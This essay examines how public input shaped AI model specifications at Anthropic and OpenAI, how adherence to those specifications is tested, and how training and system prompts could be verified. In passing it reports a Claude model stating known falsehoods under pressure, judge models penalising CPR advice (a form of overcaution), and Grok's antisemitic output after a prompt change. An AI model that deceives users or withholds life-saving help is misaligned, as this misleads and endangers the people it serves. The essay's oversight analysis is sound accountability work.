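Huang and colleagues call the choice of opening statements for Collective Constitutional AI "an inherently subjective exercise". They tried to include a range of views in the 21 statements, including that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might offend people. They doubt that the selection affected the result much, because participants added many more statements and mainly the first voters would have seen the original ones.

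This argument is reasonable for the votes on those 21 statements. But the statements also served as examples for the first participants, whose own statements then became examples for later participants. The published votes cannot show what people would have proposed after seeing different examples.

Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements that participants submitted. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand. They had set these criteria beforehand, based on existing guidelines for Polis. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. Many of the deletions probably lost no ideas, since 1,000 people answering the same question will often repeat each other.

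Relevance leaves more room for judgement. The team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible reason in 2023, but whoever wrote the statement also held a view about what an AI owes the police and its user. Other participants may never have had the chance to vote on the statement. Some models can now operate a computer, so a moderator today might well keep it.

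OpenAI's choice of prompts did more to set the agenda. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generated them from 12 principles in the February 2025 Model Spec on which people could plausibly disagree, such as "Be empathetic" and "Express uncertainty". The study could therefore reveal that people disliked something in the Spec, but was much less likely to reveal a subject that OpenAI had overlooked.

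Someone who disliked all four ready-made answers to a prompt still had to rank them, but could write their own criterion for a good answer. Other participants did not see these criteria, so they could not rate them. When Hitzig and colleagues later used the data to score models, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from its author alone. Giving less weight to one person's opinion makes sense, but a participant's criterion could not gain more ratings even if it was good.

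Organisers have to choose which questions to ask, because few members of the public would read a long specification to comment on it. But an organiser that wants a particular result can do much to produce it through its choice of questions, and a verified count would not reveal this.

### Turning answers into a specification

After the vote, Anthropic's team had to decide how many statements to keep. The median statement scored 0.70 for agreement across the two opinion groups and the cut-off was 0.723, so many statements probably fell close to it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold. They could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training, or matched the number of principles in the company's constitution instead of the number of ideas. Matching the number of ideas made the comparison between the two models fairer, but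 it also meant that how many of the public's ideas were kept depended on a document the company had written.

Three people then independently merged similar statements, so that an idea would not gain influence merely because several people had typed it, and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with another for information given "in an honest manner". However, the company's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of "harmless", so repetition could add emphasis in that document but not in the public's.

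The team also reworded each statement to suit the training method, changing as little as it could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new version compares two answers instead of setting a standard, so it favours the less rude answer even when both are rude. The public had no say in what should happen when two principles conflict. The team left that to the model, and writes that such choices will need "much more human input and care".

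Outsiders can dispute these decisions in detail because the team showed how it merged the statements. OpenAI's process is harder to retrace because more of it depended on what staff knew and discussed.

OpenAI classified a proposed change as a clarification if participants wanted what the Spec's writers already intended but the wording was ambiguous, and as a change of principle if participants wanted something the writers did not intend. Classifying a proposal this way requires knowing what the writers meant, which outsiders can only infer from the text. The distinction matters because a company can accept any number of clarifications without changing its principles.

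The internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, changes the company was already planning, and risks that were not visible in the data. Someone judging a single persuasive answer about politics, for instance, has no reason to think about what would happen if a chatbot tailored such answers to millions of people. Participants also judged sexual content without having to weigh it against children's safety. These are good reasons for somebody to review the results, but not for the company to do it alone. Staff kept revising the proposals during the review, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether they accepted the final wording.

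Hitzig and colleagues later recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The criteria from the first study predicted their choices moderately well. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the claim that the criteria captured something real about people's preferences, but it does not show whether the amended Spec matched what they wanted.

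The same data show how much a summary can leave out. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one participant criterion, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Under another, it should explain the Islamic context. OpenAI's short version, which a language model helped to produce, left out both and included a criterion to mention the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also released the full list, so readers can see what is missing.

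### Do models follow their specifications?

Huang and colleagues could offer only examples as evidence that their model followed its principles. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. But two of the researchers had read both models' constitutions and written prompts meant to bring out differences, so the examples show that the models could differ but don't measure how often they did.

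Researchers have since tested adherence on a larger scale. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write 20 test prompts for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other models to judge the answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice. OpenAI published its own test suite in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

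| Test | Models and judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Each company's models on its own document, with its own model as judge | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% |
| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Five OpenAI models on the Model Spec, with a majority of three companies' models as judge | All five complied in 76% of random scenarios, and in 18% of those where their answers differed strongly |
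| Guo and Wolfe | Six OpenAI models on 596 everyday prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking as judge | From 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking |

These percentages are not comparable because the prompts differ so much in difficulty. Google's low score may also mean little, because the test used a set of 2022 rules for Sparrow, an early chatbot. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

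The judges are a bigger problem. Under the Model Spec, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The judges had applied the wording and missed its purpose. Training on such judgements might teach a model to withhold useful help in an emergency.

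Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three judge models the same Spec and the same answers, and any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the most contentious scenarios, all five OpenAI models broke the Spec 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges decided, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Often the fault lay in the Spec, whose principles contradicted each other or were open to several readings. A public input process can easily produce a document with the same faults, because people vote on each statement separately.

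Guo and Wolfe reduce the ambiguity by giving the judge a short note with each prompt explaining what compliance means in that case. Researchers checked these notes by hand. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the top-scoring model, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Ahmed and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because scores changed little when they averaged judges from three companies instead of using each company's own judge. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are simple and the scores do not reflect how often each situation arises.

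The suite also has too few prompts to show whether a model follows a particular clause. Its 596 prompts cover 225 parts of the Spec, or between two and three prompts each. If a model broke a clause one time in ten, there would be a 73% chance that three prompts all missed it. Checking whether a change suggested by participants had taken effect would require many more prompts about that change.

Anthropic reports on its models' adherence to its constitution in system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, and gave the subject its own section in an April 2026 card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports particularly high adherence, though the company ran most of the tests itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Opus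 5. Under pressure, the newer model was also more willing than other recent Claude models to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic had trained both models towards its constitution, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic's reports are somewhat more credible because it published the worse result.

The constitution's design also makes it hard to test. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and testable, but it relies mainly on explaining its reasons because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. In *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute objected that the earlier constitution does not explicitly specify the behaviour the company intends if the model decides how to balance competing principles. An auditor then has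 no definite standard to compare the model's behaviour with.

Even a perfect score would not show that the document caused the behaviour. A model may be polite because almost all chatbot training rewards politeness, whatever its specification contains. Collective Constitutional AI provides better evidence of causation than the later audits, because its two models differed only in the constitution used to train them.

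### Proving what went into training

Chan warns that developers might respond to public input by changing the specification without changing the model. Outsiders cannot rule this out from published descriptions of the training data, which Anthropic describes only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. Researchers have looked for ways to prove what data a developer used to train a model.

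In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and checks whether the result is nearly the same. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud added further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One uses the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Their checks caught the known forgeries in experiments with small language models such as GPT-2. The auditor has to see the training data, so the method could suit an inspector bound by confidentiality but not the general public.

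A zero-knowledge proof could keep the data secret, but it takes a lot of computing. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each training step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, each step for a model with 10 billion would take more than ten days to prove, and training takes many thousands of steps.

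Faster methods would still leave a gap between the specification and the training material. Anthropic has experimented with training on fictional stories, documents that discuss who Claude is, and example conversations. A proof could show that the model was trained on a particular story, but someone would still have to read the story to judge whether it expresses a principle that participants voted for.

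A developer can also change a model's behaviour after training through the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation. Chan gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its prompt. Chan mentions hardware-signed attestation as one remedy. The computer running the model signs a statement that lets outsiders confirm that the prompt in use matches the published one. Attestation could slow the system down, and it would not reveal anything about training.

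A specification may also cover only some of a company's models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and that the company told *Time* it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. People who helped write a constitution could therefore have no influence on some of the uses that worry them most.

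### Who should have the last word

Developers argue that they must keep the final decision because they know about risks and technical limits that participants cannot see. OpenAI's internal review followed this reasoning. It is also hard to keep false participants out of surveys, which strengthens the developers' case. If 50 bought or automated votes pushed a harmful rule through, a company with a veto could stop it, while a company that had promised to follow the result would have to break its promise or train a worse model.

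A company that organises a vote and can veto results manipulated by outsiders can also veto a genuine result that would cost it money, and it can describe either decision as a matter of safety. Participants can't tell the difference unless they can see the company's reasons and someone independent can assess them.

Abiri argues that openness does not give a company authority, and that publishing a document "does not make its authors accountable to those it governs". Abiri does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but is frustrated that the company showed in 2023 that public participation was possible and then published a constitution that does not refer to the experiment. Abiri also treats the 50% overlap between the public and company documents as a 50% divergence, but that comparison used the 2023 constitution, and the researchers counted the overlaps by hand. Abiri goes too far in claiming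 that the 2026 document contains none of the experiment's lessons, because the experiment could have influenced the document without being mentioned in it. The criticism about authority does not depend on this claim, since nobody outside the company could have required it to use the results.

Other critics worry that consultation can make a company look accountable without giving people any power. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam describe digital participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. Both warn that unless institutions commit to acting on the results, online platforms can attract participants without giving them real influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about random selection and deliberation have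 inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy, and argues for a broader agenda. Funding can influence which questions researchers ask, much as the choice of prompts affects what a survey covers, but it does not make the research wrong.

The companies' researchers share some of this concern. Huang and colleagues write that they take seriously the responsibility of invoking the public will to justify a model's principles, and avoid claiming that their participants speak for the United States. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limitations of its study, because people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated parts.

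One response is to have an independent body run the process instead of the companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. The assembly would address how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI, rather than which values a model should have, but their argument for independence applies to both.

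Landemore and Tang compare the AI race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Because they all prefer the stag, they will cooperate without a ruler to force them if they are confident that the others will stay. Landemore and Tang conclude that slowing AI development requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply.

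OpenAI's measure of public agreement has a similar weakness, because the company chose the prompts, wrote the Spec and used its own model to interpret the Spec. An independent body could choose different prompts and judges, and ask participants whether they accepted the conclusions. That body would still depend on OpenAI to train the model, and it would need protection from whoever funded it or appointed its staff.

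*Noema*, which published Landemore and Tang's essay, has also published an opposing view. *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that the heads of AI companies may now be best placed to run a global deliberation, because their products could put the same question to hundreds of millions of people within a week. No citizens' assembly can match that reach. But asking more people doesn't correct a slanted question, and a company using its own chatbot would control the questions, the conversation and the summary.

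*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. On that view, a model specification suits an assembly quite well, because much of it concerns values. The piece cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into specific proposals. The convention also shows the limits of an assembly without power. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", but the government and parliament later rejected or weakened many of them.

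### Making the organiser's decisions checkable

Organisers can make many of these decisions checkable without new cryptography by publishing their rules before they see any answers, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial. Anthropic's team says it set its moderation criteria in advance, and a dated public copy would have proved it. Registration would matter even more for a cut-off so close to the median score, because an organiser who has seen the scores can move the line slightly to admit or exclude a particular statement. There is no sign that Anthropic's team did so, and tying the number of ideas to an existing document left it little freedom to move the line.

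A log of edits lets people follow a statement from the participant's words to the final text. OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its specification, such as the *Model Spec* (2025) of 27 October, so readers can see what changed. The Future of Life Institute listed that version's main additions, including guidance on delusions and mania. Comparing versions does not show whether participants, safety staff or a product launch prompted a change, so a complete log would have to link each change to its source.

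When a company publishes its reasons for rejecting proposals, outsiders can challenge its judgement. For example, if it calls a proposal infeasible, critics can point to a competitor's model that already does what participants asked for. Vague reasons, such as a reference to internal policy, are much harder to challenge.

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework that helps people assess what a company has promised. It ranks arrangements by how much decision-making power an organisation has passed to a democratic process. Both companies' studies would rank low because the companies ran them and kept the right to decide what to do with the results. The framework cannot show that a count was honest or that a model follows its specification. But if a company states before a vote how far the result will bind it, people can later compare that promise with what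 the company did.

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Registering rules in advance | Whether the organiser changed the questions, moderation criteria or cut-off after seeing answers | Whether the rules were fair, or moderators applied them evenly |
| Log of edits | How participants' words became a clause | Whether the model follows the clause |
| Reasons for rejected proposals | Which results the company declined, and whether its arguments hold | Whether those were its real reasons |
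| Outside organiser | Whether someone without a stake in the product reaches the same conclusions | What the company does with them |
| Participants' approval of the final text | Whether the wording expresses what they meant | Whether the company trains on it |
| Democracy Levels | How much power the company promised to give up | Whether each step was honest |
| Independent adherence tests | How often the model's answers match the text | Whether the text caused the behaviour |
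| Signed system prompts | Whether the published instructions are the ones in use | What happened in training |

The later steps depend most on the company's cooperation. Chan proposes that developers report a test result for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why there is none, and that they keep a public list of serious violations. The company could make one employee responsible for adherence to the specification and say whether staff may report serious violations to outsiders. The law already requires a little of this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, but they probably have to document adherence only for behaviours connected with large-scale risks. That requirement would not cover most of what participants in the two studies asked for, such as impartiality, accessibility and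 a respectful tone.

Chan also points out that publishing adherence results could make specifications worse. A developer under pressure to report high scores may write vague clauses or leave out those that are hard to follow. For example, the developer would probably keep a public request for respectful answers, because almost any polite reply satisfies it, but might drop or weaken a request that the chatbot always name its sources, because anyone could notice when it didn't.
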